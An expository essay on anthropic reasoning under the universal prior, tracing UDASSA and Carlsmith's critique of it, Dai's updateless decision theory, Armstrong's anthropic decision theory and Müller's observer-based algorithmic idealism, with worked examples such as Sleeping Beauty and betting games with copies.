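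A locator could instead search for observers of a certain kind and pick one from the resulting list. Your weight then depends on the fraction of the list that shares your data, and adding observers with different data lowers it. These ways of locating an observer correspond to Page's three rules for a large universe. Addresses of the same length in every universe give his volume weighting, addresses that cover the whole universe give volume averaging, and a list of observers gives observational averaging. Page had to choose between the rules, but under the universal prior the choice depends on program lengths, which nobody knows.

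### The chocolate game

In the sequel, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, Steiner defended the philosopher with a betting game. Omega, an all-powerful experimenter, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy you. The view he opposes holds that locating each copy takes one extra bit, so you should assign probability one-half to being uncopied and one-quarter to being each copy. Omega later shoots one of the copies. Locating the survivor no longer takes the extra bit, so the odds between copied and uncopied return to even.

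Omega offers three deals in chocolate bars, the last one after the shooting. Each deal looks favourable to someone who uses these probabilities.

| Deal | Uncopied | Surviving copy | Copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the copying | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Before the shooting | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| After the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

If you accept all three, you break even if you were never copied, and both copies lose.

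A commenter replied that surviving is evidence. Before the shooting, being uncopied was twice as probable as being the copy that survives, so afterwards the probabilities should be two-thirds and one-third. The last deal then has an expected loss of about 0.6 bars, and you should refuse it. Steiner answered that a locator that searches for a person with your history finds only one match once the other copy is dead. But the dead copy is still in the universe's history, so a locator that ignores it must specify someone who lives past a certain time, and specifying the time takes bits.

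Someone else pointed out that if locators are coordinates, you should assign a probability of two-thirds to having been copied and refuse the first deal. Omega's scheme therefore works only against a person who switches to another kind of locator halfway through. This is a good reason to be consistent about locators, but a weak one to prefer SIA.

### Sleeping Beauty in bits

In the standard Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of one-third because there are three possible wakings. Critics of Solomonoff induction often assume that it gives one-half, because specifying "heads" takes one bit and already settles the day, while specifying a waking after tails takes two bits, one for "tails" and one for the day. Each waking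 after tails therefore has half the weight of the waking after heads.

*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues that this leaves out programs that begin with the day. "Tuesday" takes one bit and already implies tails, so the Tuesday waking has as much weight as the waking after heads. The Monday waking after tails takes two bits, but it can be specified in two ways, "Monday, tails" and "tails, Monday", which have a combined weight of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. All three wakings therefore have equal weight, so the probability of heads is one-third.

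The trick depends on a machine that accepts the day and the coin in either order with the same program length. If the coin is part of the world's description and the day is part of the locator, a program has to produce the world first, and the answer is one-half again. The post conjectures but can't prove that alternative descriptions, such as "the one after the first observer" for the second observer, restore SIA for any number of copies. The earlier sum shows why a proof would be hard. Locators that mark their own ends have a total weight of at most one, so they can't keep adding equal amounts for ever.

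The post also gives an intuitive case for SIA. Omega has pressed a button that tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the button kills all but a trillion of the universe's trillion trillion trillion observers, chosen at random. If it lands tails, nothing happens. You are still alive, so tails seems overwhelmingly likely. That is hard to deny, but you were alive before Omega pressed the button and could have died. The presumptuous philosopher never faced a comparable risk, unless he thinks he existed before he had a body and might never have received one.

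### Carlsmith's two assumptions

When we add the bits of x to the bits of U, we assume that programs have these parts. In November 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long critique of UDASSA in which he separates two assumptions behind this step.

His work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs that print your observations simulate a world and extract the data of some observer in it. His input-tape assumption is that one stretch of the program encodes the world and another encodes the extraction. The first could hold without the second, because a machine could simulate a world and extract an observer using a program whose instructions for the two tasks can't be told apart. We then couldn't hold the world fixed and compare the lengths of the locators.

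Carlsmith considers the work-tape assumption the safer of the two but finds little argument for it. Writing out an experience bit by bit would certainly take a long program, but that rules out only one alternative among infinitely many programs. He finds it somewhat circular to argue that, because we are observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, its best programs must describe such observers. If it is an open question whether the induction would lead us to an external world, we shouldn't assume both that the world is there and that the induction always gets such things right.

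He objects to the input-tape assumption because a shorter program might use the same bits twice. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits. The instruction "now read the laws again as a coordinate" takes only a few more bits, yet it picks out one place among 2^1000. That place would have an enormous weight because of an accident of notation, and the length of its locator could not be separated from the length of the world's description.

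In a conversation with Carlsmith, Christiano said that he didn't straightforwardly endorse the two-part picture and hadn't meant his 2011 post that way. Someone else there exclaimed that he himself had based his whole worldview on misreading the post.

### Joe in the numbered rooms

Carlsmith then grants both assumptions for the sake of argument. In his version of Sleeping Beauty, God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he creates one man named Joe in a white room numbered 0. If it lands tails, he creates two identical Joes, in rooms 0 and 1. The locator is an instruction to take the observations from a numbered room, followed by the room's number in binary. Both 0 and 1 have one digit, so the three possible Joes have equal weight, and each should give heads a probability of one-third.

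The agreement with SIA depends on how the rooms are labeled. In Carlsmith's setup, each symbol of a program's input is equally likely to be 0, 1 or an end marker, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. If the rooms were numbered from 1, the second Joe's room number would be 10 in binary, one digit longer than the first Joe's. The weights would be 1 for heads and 1 + 1/3 for tails, and the probability of heads would rise to 3/7, or about 43%.

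With more rooms, the weights become much more unequal. Decimal 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so the Joe in room 1 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so the Joe in room 1 has over a billion times the weight of the Joe in room 1,000,000. Both SSA and SIA would give every Joe the same probability.

Carlsmith calls this effect "soul magnetism", as if rooms with short numbers were more likely to attract souls. He doesn't dismiss it, because it solves a problem that SIA can't. Suppose God creates a million Joes if the coin lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. Under SIA, Joe must be certain of tails and then divide his confidence equally among infinitely many rooms, which is impossible with ordinary probabilities. It is also hard to use SIA to compare an infinite universe crowded with Joes to one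 where they are rare.

With the weights above, the calculation is easy. There are 2^(d−1) rooms whose numbers have d digits, counting from room 1, and each has a weight proportional to 3^−d. Together they have

2^(d−1) × 3^−d = (1/3) × (2/3)^(d−1),

which adds up to exactly 1 over all values of d. The first million rooms account for 99.97% of that total. Joe's probability for the infinite world is therefore 50.01%, and if he is in it, there is one chance in three that he is in room 1. The extra infinity of Joes makes almost no difference, so Joe isn't presumptuous either.

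Weights that give well-behaved probabilities can still fail to rank infinite worlds by value. In a later essay, *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith considers using the same weights to compare the total value of such worlds. If the value in each room grows as fast as its weight shrinks, every room contributes the same amount, and the total is infinite. A world where everyone is a million times better off also has an infinite total, so the sum can't rank it higher. Christiano suggested to him that weighting brief experiences instead of whole lives might help, because a life can be any length, while a single moment may hold only a limited amount of value.

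### The price of favouritism

An objection to the numbered rooms is that the Joes are physically alike and equally real, so a short binary number on the door doesn't seem relevant to who anyone is likely to be. Other simple locators would favour the tallest person in a crowd, or whoever was standing next to a large sign. A reader of Christiano's post had asked whether living near a supermassive black hole would give a person more weight. Christiano replied that his theory predicts many effects of this kind, but that a black hole is probably too complicated to describe for this one to matter much.

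Carlsmith brings out the oddity with a bet. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, without letting you remember the other waking, and you care only about your present self. The weights give you a 75% chance of being in room 1. Someone offers you $30 if you are there, in exchange for $70 if you are in room 2. Your expected gain is

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so you accept. But you reason identically in both rooms, so each time God repeats the experiment, the two of you lose $40 between you. Carlsmith doesn't expect to walk out and find that he was in room 1 three times out of four.

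Defenders can say that room numbers oversimplify. The true locator might treat the first few million Joes almost equally and discriminate only when their numbers become absurdly large. This would bring back ordinary judgements in ordinary cases, but Carlsmith sees a conflict with the view's other advantage. If the first trillion Joes have nearly equal weights, a world with a trillion Joes has nearly a trillion times the weight of a world with one, and the presumptuous philosopher is right again. In finite worlds, reducing the favouritism always strengthens the preference for large populations.

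This conflict seems to be the most important result in Carlsmith's critique, because it holds for any list of weights and doesn't depend on guesses about programs. The bet is weaker evidence. An average over both wakings counts them equally, and that is just what someone who accepts unequal weights denies. But it does make the cost of denying it clear. (Some defenders say that the weights measure how much they care about each person instead of where they are likely to be. Carlsmith finds it ethically dubious to care 27 times as much about the man in room 1.)

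### Which locator is shortest?

Carlsmith's deeper complaint is that all these examples use locators that people happened to think of. Suppose the shortest locator instead chooses at random from the members of some reference class. If Beauty is the only member, her one waking after heads gets all the probability, while her two wakings after tails split the same amount. Her credence in heads is then one-half, as under SSA. The universal prior would therefore support either side of the Sleeping Beauty dispute, depending on how the shortest locator works, and nobody has written that program.

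He makes the same point about Christiano's computers. A locator gives extra weight to thick wires if it selects arrangements of atoms, but not if it selects computers, or patterns of cause and effect. Christiano needs a reason to think that the shortest locator selects arrangements of atoms, and his splitting case doesn't provide one.

Carlsmith describes an elaborate coin toss to show how little anyone can say. If it lands heads, God creates ten identical people in ten rooms, numbered from left to right with the first ten primes. From right to left, the people's hats get larger, and pigeons on every second hat sing less and less popular Britney Spears songs. If it lands tails, there are 90 such rooms, and the pigeons have neurons of gold. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10, and SSA gives it 1/2. Using the universal prior would require knowing whether the shortest locator refers to primes,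 hats, pigeons or something else.

One could respond by spreading one's confidence over possible locators. This works fairly well within the ten rooms, because someone who has no idea which person is easiest to find can treat all ten as equally likely, even if she believes that one of them has far more weight. But there is no equally natural way to weigh heads against tails, where the candidate locators give answers from 1/10 to 1/2 and beyond. The approach also fails for an infinite row of rooms, which can't all be treated as equally likely. Carlsmith compares this with the rough calculations people do with Bayes' theorem, which are useful because they resemble the ideal calculation, whereas a guess about an unknown locator doesn't resemble Solomonoff induction at all.

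Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark. If the program already contains the laws of physics, a locator can pick out a particle with few bits, whereas "the observations of an observer" is a complicated, philosophically disputed notion. A locator that took bits at random from the simulated universe would almost never produce a person's stream of experience. The observed history rules out programs that print a quark's record, but those programs had most of the weight beforehand, so the theory poorly predicted what kind of thing would be observing. Carlsmith concedes that SSA and SIA don't explain this either, since both assume that you are an observer.

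### What defenders have said since

Carlsmith asked for someone to work out what UDASSA implies about real problems, and one blogger later tried. Picking one person out of 8 trillion takes ten more bits than picking one out of 8 billion, so the people alive at any time would share roughly the same total weight however many of them there were. A crowded future would then not make it surprising that we live so early, and the doomsday argument would lose most of its force. The blogger also concluded that we are probably not in a simulation, because a program has to decode the computer before it can decode the simulated brain. If the extra decoding added a kilobyte to the program, an uploaded mind would have about 2^−8000 times the weight of a biological one.

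Both results depend on the choice of locator, as Carlsmith had warned. The blogger's locator specifies a date and then a person alive on that date. If it picked at random from everyone who will ever live, a longer future would shrink each person's share, and the doomsday argument would return in full. The kilobyte is also a guess. A digital mind might be easier to decode than a brain, just as a program can read the Oxford file of *Finnegans Wake* more easily from a disk than from a printed page.

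The blogger and Christiano disagree even about thick wires. The blogger holds that a locator can search for the pattern of the computer's circuits wherever it occurs, so slicing the wires or adding identical copies barely changes the weight of the experience. In *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding*, mako yass (2021) treated the link between minds and their weights as an open problem. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* notes that many people say they believe in "something vaguely like UDASSA" while seriously disagreeing with it. The essay proposes replacing the single universal distribution with a weighted set of distributions, chosen so that the value at stake in each is finite.

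Another response, from a LessWrong writer, removes the boundary that Carlsmith questioned. It fixes the world as the program that runs every program and leaves everything else to the locator, so nobody has to assume that the description of the world ends at a certain bit. But Hutter's accounting shows that this moves the laws of our universe into the locator, so finding the shortest locator becomes a larger problem.

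Defenders also like that the theory handles cases with no clear number of observers, such as a half-divided computer or a quantum state in the middle of branching. SSA and SIA have to count observers, whereas a sum over programs gives an answer without counting them. Carlsmith accepts this as an advantage in principle, provided the shortest locator doesn't itself contain a counting rule.

Some say that UDASSA is less dogmatic than its rivals, because its sum includes locators that behave like SSA and others that behave like SIA. According to the LessWrong page *UDASSA*, a sampling rule that takes 50 bits to describe can never outperform the universal prior by a factor of more than about 2^50. Carlsmith replies that anyone can divide their confidence between SSA and SIA without using programs. The bound is also less helpful for copies than for ordinary predictions, because a long record of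 coin tosses can eventually overwhelm a 50-bit handicap, while copies with identical data have no record from which to learn how the weight is divided.

How much copies count also depends on the choice of universal machine. In a later exchange on LessWrong, a supporter of UDASSA acknowledged that for any computable compromise between "every copy counts in full" and "extra copies count for nothing", there should be a machine that implements it. The supporter thought this explained why the theory hadn't cleared up a critic's confusion about copies, but the critic replied that this missed his point. A trillion copies are worth at most about 40 bits, and two reasonable machines can easily differ by that much.

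## 2009 to 2021: choosing without settling which branch one is in

A defender of UDASSA has to work out how likely an observer is to be each of her copies, and the answer depends on the choice of locator and machine. Dai, who first proposed the theory, had turned against it by 2007. He came to believe that someone with copies can decide what to do without assigning a probability to being any one of them. In 2009 he built this idea into updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a single policy for every place where its data occurs.

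### Ninety copies and one family

Dai posted a thought experiment to a mailing list in 2007 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer and won't let you out. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, and you have to guess whether it shows 0. If you guess correctly, he will support your family. If the die shows 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

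There are 91 copies of you if the die shows 0, and one copy for each of the other nine results. If you treat yourself as a random selection from these 100 copies, the probability of 0 is 91%. Dai would still guess that the die doesn't show 0, because his family gets the money only once, however many copies earn it, and that answer supports them in nine outcomes out of ten.

Suppose the prize were instead a chocolate bar for every copy that guesses correctly.

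| Policy | Chance that the family gets support | Expected number of chocolate bars |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "0" | 1/10 | 1/10 × 91 = 9.1 |
| Guess "not 0" | 9/10 | 9/10 × 1 = 0.9 |

If you want your copies to have as many bars as possible, the new prize reverses the best policy. Both columns use the die's ordinary probabilities, not a probability that you are in the world with 91 copies.

Some readers replied that the 91% could still be correct, since you might expect to find that the die shows 0 and still guess otherwise for your family's sake. Another reader thought the universal prior would give 10% anyway, because picking out one of 90 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits. So the example shows only that you can make this decision without the probability. Someone who wants to know what she will see next may still want one. As Dai's example of repeated copying showed, UDASSA doesn't readily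 provide it, because it doesn't link one moment to the next.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, adds that nobody knows what would make one universal machine the right one, and that uncomputable structures may exist. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but then he had to choose a set theory, and the descriptions would still leave out some conceivable devices. He also worried that an AI built on UDASSA could never accept an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever it observed. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* quotes Dai's later remark to Christiano that UDASSA had been his main approach until he gave it up for UDT.

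### A policy instead of a probability

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent as a program that receives a string X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. A world is another program, which may run the agent many times. Whatever the agent returns for X, it returns everywhere that X occurs, so Dai has it consider all those places at once. In its later form, the rule is:

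Choose the policy π that maximises the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(w, π).

A policy π assigns an output to every possible input. P(w) is the prior weight of the world w, and U(w, π) measures how good w is if the agent follows π everywhere in it.

Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, while the later version chooses a whole policy at once. *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out both versions formally. The difference matters when copies need to act differently. Suppose Omega numbers two copies of you 1 and 2, and each gets $10 only if one picks option A and the other picks option B. The policy "A for number 1, B for number 2" gets them both the money, but copies who each choose separately have no way to coordinate.

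P(w) stays the same whatever the agent observes, which is why the theory is called "updateless". Learning takes place in the policy instead. When the agent looks for the best response to X, it can ignore every world in which that response makes no difference. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent predicts the colour of each draw, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the right colour. Over all possible orders, it does best by reporting the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After seeing one red ball, it gives red a probability of 4/9, the same as Bayesian updating would give.

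UDT departs from Bayes' theorem when the response to X matters in worlds where X never occurs. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads and update on it, you gain nothing by paying. But if Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying has an expected value before the toss of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

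The rule also removes the locator from the prior. If a world contains X in a thousand places, the agent doesn't have to specify which one it occupies. Even the short program that prints every string isn't a problem, because its output doesn't depend on what the agent chooses.

The program that runs all programs is harder to handle because it runs the agent infinitely often, so U has to specify how much each run matters. Quantum branches raise the same problem. Suppose an outcome has a Born probability of 0.9, and a bet pays you $1 if it occurs and costs you $2 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 if U weights the branches by the Born rule, but it loses $0.50 on average if U weights them equally. An agent can choose without knowing which branch it is in, but it needs weights for the branches, and UDT treats those weights as part of what the agent values. Some philosophers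 of physics similarly interpret the Born rule as how much a person should care about each of her future branches.

### What Beauty should pay

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) applies the idea to Sleeping Beauty. Until she learns what day it is, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what she should then do. (The first version, *Anthropic decision theory*, dates from 2011.) Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She must decide the highest price x she would pay.

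Suppose she wants her wakings to have as much money as possible in total. After heads she buys one worthless coupon, and after tails she buys two that pay out, so the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average per waking, the tails term is (1 − x) instead of 2(1 − x), and her limit is 50p. These are the prices that SIA and SSA would recommend to someone who considered only her own coupon. Armstrong gets both from a fair coin and a statement of what Beauty wants.

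Selfishness is ambiguous. Armstrong imagines two possible women, Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except in name. Tails creates both, and heads creates one or the other with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she doesn't care what happens when only Snow White exists. Buying at price x is then worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to her, so the most she should pay is again 67p. If she identifies with whichever woman heads creates, because either would have her psychology, the most she should pay is 50p.

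The choice of reference class in SSA also resembles a choice about whose welfare Beauty values. Suppose she wants to raise the average welfare of a population that includes N other people. Her limit is then (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N) pounds, which is 50p with no others, 65p with ten and about 66p with a hundred. A larger reference class moves SSA's probabilities towards SIA's in a similar way.

Beauty can count purchases on both days because she could have committed on Sunday to a policy. For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong uses what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. For identical copies, the belief that they will choose the same is self-confirming, but the belief that they will choose differently isn't, because they would still choose the same.

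He then returns to the presumptuous philosopher, assuming that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher gains from only one winning bet in either universe, so he bets at even odds. A philosopher who adds up everyone's welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, because all his counterparts there win too. His bet reflects the amount at stake, though it can look like overconfidence. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik likewise suggests that altruists should act as if the multiverse were huge, since their copies would then do more good together.

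A similar analysis applies to the doomsday argument. Suppose humanity will number 100 trillion people if some event X happens and 100 billion if it doesn't, and that X and an unrelated event Y each have a probability of one-half. Someone who wants to raise average welfare is offered either £1 if X happens or £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average more in a small population, and only the second offer can pay out when the population is small, so she values it about 500 times as highly as the first. This makes her seem to fear extinction, although she gives X and Y the same probability.

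According to Armstrong, the theory also works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded. This excludes anyone who adds up the welfare of her copies without limit, the case that caused problems for SIA.

### The chocolate game again

These distinctions help with Steiner's betting game. In the game, Omega may copy you, offers three deals in chocolate bars, and shoots one copy before the last deal. A commenter on *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* objected that the game relies on unstated assumptions about what the players value. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to maximise its own reward, would have no reason to care about its copies.

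The table gives the expected value of each deal in bars, with even odds of copying and three ways of valuing copies.

| Deal | Total over all copies | Average over all copies, living or dead | Average over living copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the copying | −0.9 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Before the shooting | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| After the shooting | +0.05 | −0.475 | +0.05 |

Someone who adds up the bars refuses the first deal, and someone who averages over everyone refuses the last. Only a player who averages over the living accepts all three, because the shooting changes who is in her average. The commenter is right that the value of each deal depends on how much copies matter. But accepting all three benefits nobody, so even a selfish player has a reason not to.

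### Caring about simple worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai asks what the prior weights mean. They could express beliefs about which world is real or, if all worlds are real, about which one he is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much he cares about each. Every interpretation needs a starting distribution, and every such distribution seems arbitrary, since even the universal prior depends on which machine someone chose. Dai leans towards interpreting the weights as how much he cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

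He later told Christiano that how much we care about something doesn't have to match the universal prior exactly, because human values are complicated. Someone could therefore use the universal prior as a rough guide and still refuse to care twice as much about a mind because it runs on a computer with thicker wires.

In February 2014, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended a similar view in an imaginary conversation on LessWrong. One speaker hears about creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. He hopes they survive, even after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation. He cares less when he hears that the rules of their world take millions of bits to describe. He says he doesn't need to believe simple worlds exist more, because he already cares about them more and would make the same decisions either way. His friend asks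 why, then, we seem to live in a simple world. He replies that calling this unlikely assumes the measure of existence he rejects.

Carlsmith's complaint about the numbered rooms also applies to this sort of concern. He imagines apologising to the Joe in room 100 for giving the Joe in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. Caring more about the Joe in room 1 is coherent, he says, but so is caring more about people with blond hair, and everyone else's suffering is just as real. The selfish version seems no better, because someone who might be in either room would have to care less about her own arm if she turned out to be in room 100.

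Garrabrant answered a similar complaint by saying that he does try to value all worlds equally. But there are infinitely many, so he has to choose a measure, and weighting by program length feels to him like the closest thing to equality. Dai showed how equal concern could lead to this weighting. If you care equally about every infinite string of input to a universal machine, you care more about worlds with short programs because more of the strings produce them.

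This helps only if equal treatment is owed to input strings rather than to people. Carlsmith objects to treating people unequally, and the two Joes live in the same world. UDT can meet his objection by using program length to set P(w) and having U count everyone in w equally. But in a world with infinitely many people, the total may be infinite, so unequal weights are hard to avoid entirely.

Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, doubts that anyone's concern for possible worlds falls as steeply with program length as the universal prior does. Suppose a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally. A world where this happens takes a longer program, so someone who weighted worlds strictly by program length would hardly plan for it. Yet Benya thinks it sensible to act as if some worlds are more real than others until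 such a voice speaks, and to act differently afterwards.

### What an experiment can settle

We can still make ordinary predictions if we treat them as preparation. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* defines anticipating an event as spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised as having spent that time on something else. On this account, you can still use a forecast of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

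Sleeping Beauty's forecast depends on her values. Matolcsi offers her, at each waking, either a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads or a piece if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If two pieces that she will forget are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she compares a one-half chance of chocolate with

½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²),

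and is indifferent when p is about 0.38. Matolcsi therefore won't give a probability in such cases until someone specifies the bet.

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked Dai why, if the weights are preferences, people don't choose weights that make everything turn out well. Dai replied by asking whether the commenter would really spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone convinced him that every possible world is real. Most people wouldn't, because they also care about the worlds where they lose. But this reply only describes what people happen to value, and it doesn't show that someone who cared only about the winning worlds would be mistaken.

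In the discussion of Benya's essay, another commenter, kokotajlod, argued that in a universe where everything possible happens somewhere, you could insist that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter and explain that you care most about your copies in solar systems that have one. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between this defence and his own, though from his point of view simple things really do matter more. Kokotajlod then imagined people with different simplicity priors who disagree about what a huge particle collider will find. After the experiment, those who turned out to be wrong could say that they hadn't predicted anything and must live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about most.

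The losers would still have learned in a practical sense, because their policies specify what to do after each possible result, and once a result occurs, only the worlds that contain it matter to those choices. Dai also suggested that a brain holds too little information for anyone's weights of concern to differ too much from a universal prior. If so, the convergence theorem should apply to these weights as it does to beliefs, and the two groups' later bets would tend to agree.

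But the experiment would no longer show that either group had been wrong. Normally, a theory that gives the observed result a probability of one in a million loses credibility to a rival that gives it a much higher probability. If the number instead measures how much a physicist cares about the worlds where that result happens, she can admit that she prepared badly for it and still deny that she made a mistake, because she cared very little about those worlds.

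## 2017 to 2026: starting from the observer instead of the world

An updateless agent doesn't need to know which copy of herself she is, but she still needs weights for the worlds that her policy affects. In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller doesn't assume a world, so a program doesn't have to find the observer's branch in one. In his theory, which he first circulated in 2017, he starts with the observer's present state and asks only which state comes next.

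Müller wants one rule for answering the question "What will I see next?" because physics doesn't always provide an answer. Quantum theory provides one when a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, but there is no agreed answer for someone who has copies across a vast universe, or who is about to have her brain scanned and simulated on a computer. His rule should cover all these cases and agree with physics in the laboratory.

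### The chance of the next state

An observer state is all the information in an observer at one moment, including her current observations and her conscious and unconscious memories. Müller represents it as a finite string of bits, something like a raw copy of a brain's contents. Every finite string counts as the state of some conceivable observer, though almost none of these observers resemble a person.

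The state grows by one bit at a time, so an observer in state x moves either to x0 or to x1. The 2019 paper postulates that the chance of the new bit being a is

P(a, given x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

This is Solomonoff's prediction with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. In the toy example at the start, an observer in state 010101 has a 93% chance of moving to 0101010. Solomonoff treats that number as how strongly to expect a 0, while Müller treats it as the objective chance that the observer gets a 0, whether or not she can form expectations. An insect crawling over the edge of a table, for example, has a high chance of entering a state of falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

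The chance depends only on x. Müller's postulate therefore supplies the link between one moment and the next that UDASSA left open.

He calls this version of his postulates "deficient" because it doesn't allow forgetting. Each state contains all the earlier ones, but a person can forget some of what she knew. He hopes to replace the formula with one that lets states shrink, and treats the current one as an approximation for observers who forget little.

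A further postulate is that a prediction counts only if it holds for every universal machine. The meaning of the individual bits then doesn't matter either, because swapping all the 0s and 1s gives the same set of priors.

### How a world appears

Müller first proves that regularities persist. The theorem applies to any property that a program can check and that an observer's next state can always have again, such as "at least 90% of the bits are 1s". If all her states so far have had the property, the chance that the next one lacks it tends to zero as her record grows, and the sum of these chances over all steps is finite. The theorem also covers contrived properties like "the last bit is 1 until step N and 0 from then on", because it only describes the long run. Müller expects simple regularities to settle sooner.

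His main theorem concerns whole systems of laws. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over histories, and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. Then

the chance that the observer's probabilities converge to those of μ ≥ 2^−K(μ).

The proof rests on the set of histories on which the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to those of μ. This set has probability one under μ, so by dominance it has probability at least 2^−K(μ) under M. In the toy example, where the fair coin takes three bits to describe, there is at least a one in eight chance that the observer's future will eventually behave like a series of fair coin flips.

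Besides printing her state, the program that generates μ reads random bits and keeps other data on its work tape. She can predict her next observations by modelling those data, much as a person predicts pain from a falling brick. Müller identifies this computation with her external world. It starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, so if she reasons backwards far enough, she arrives at something like a Big Bang. No machine has to run the computation, and in a later paper he calls such computations convenient fictions.

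This result is weaker than the phrase "external world" suggests. The five-bit program "print 01 forever" also counts as a world, though it contains no space, objects or people. The guaranteed minimum chance of any particular world can also be tiny. It is below 2^−16,000 if the laws of physics take 16,000 bits, as Hutter guesses. Müller accepts that the exact laws are a matter of chance and claims only that they should be simple. But the theorem only gives each simple world a larger minimum chance than each complicated one. There are far more complicated worlds, and the theorem doesn't compare the total chances of the two groups. Müller also doesn't know whether convergence to some computable distribution is certain.

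A program for μ also needs a locator, because it has to describe both the laws and the observer's place among the things they produce. A world in which she is hard to find is therefore as unlikely for Müller as it is under Hutter's rule. However, he does not need to choose between many-worlds and collapse, because he treats two programs that give her the same probabilities as two descriptions of one world, like two coordinate systems.

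### When two observers share a world

Suppose Alice seems to live in such a world, and something in it, which she calls Bob, contains a growing string of bits. Her world gives a probability for each way Bob's string could continue. The postulate separately gives probabilities for what an observer in Bob's state will see next. Alice may be almost certain that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, but that doesn't settle whether an observer in Bob's state is likely to see a sunrise.

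Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as Bob's string grows, with probability one according to Alice's world. The proof requires that a program can find Bob in that world and read off his string, and that the string never loses a bit or permanently stops growing. Under these conditions, the string has a computable distribution, which Solomonoff induction learns. Real people forget and die, so they satisfy the conditions only approximately.

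When the probabilities differ, Bob is what Müller calls a probabilistic zombie. Müller conjectures, without a formal proof, that this happens if Bob's string is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world plus Bob's location in it. Suppose the laws and the location take 16,111 bits to describe, by Hutter's estimates, and Bob's string has only 100 bits. A program that stores those 100 bits and then prints zeros is about 16,000 bits shorter than one that computes Alice's world, so her world has almost no influence on what Bob sees next. Her world starts to matter once it saves more bits on Bob's record than it takes to describe. If it saves half a bit for every bit of the record, this happens at about 32,000 bits, far less than a human brain is likely to hold.

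The zombie Bob whom Alice goes on seeing still has a state, and every state is the state of some observer, so he isn't an empty body. But an observer who was in Bob's earlier state has most likely gone on to a different state. In an updated version of *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller (2026) replaced "zombie" with "changeling", after the being that a demon leaves in place of a stolen child. In his example, you watch Charlie, who lives in a simulation on your computer, and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen will be astonished. But you didn't alter the state she was in just before, and an observer in that state will probably see no rabbit.

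Death is a more extreme case. In Alice's world, a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. The postulate gives every state a next state, so Bob's own sequence of states never ends, however likely Alice is to see him die. Müller calls this subjective immortality. He can't say what Bob would experience, but suspects that Bob would lose most of his memory. Until the theory allows forgetting, subjective immortality looks more like a result of how Müller set up the strings than a discovery about death.

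### Boltzmann brains without counting

Suppose Bob remembers an ordinary life on a planet, and his universe also contains 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same state x as him by chance. The Bob on the planet will next see something ordinary, and the brains will see disorder. If Bob counts copies, he should expect disorder with odds of 10^90 to 1.

Müller replies that Bob can't ask which copy he is, because Bob is the state x, and the planet and the Boltzmann brains all contain it. He can still ask whether an ordinary or a disordered continuation is more probable given x, and the answer depends only on algorithmic probability. It would be the same if the universe contained no Boltzmann brains or only Boltzmann brains.

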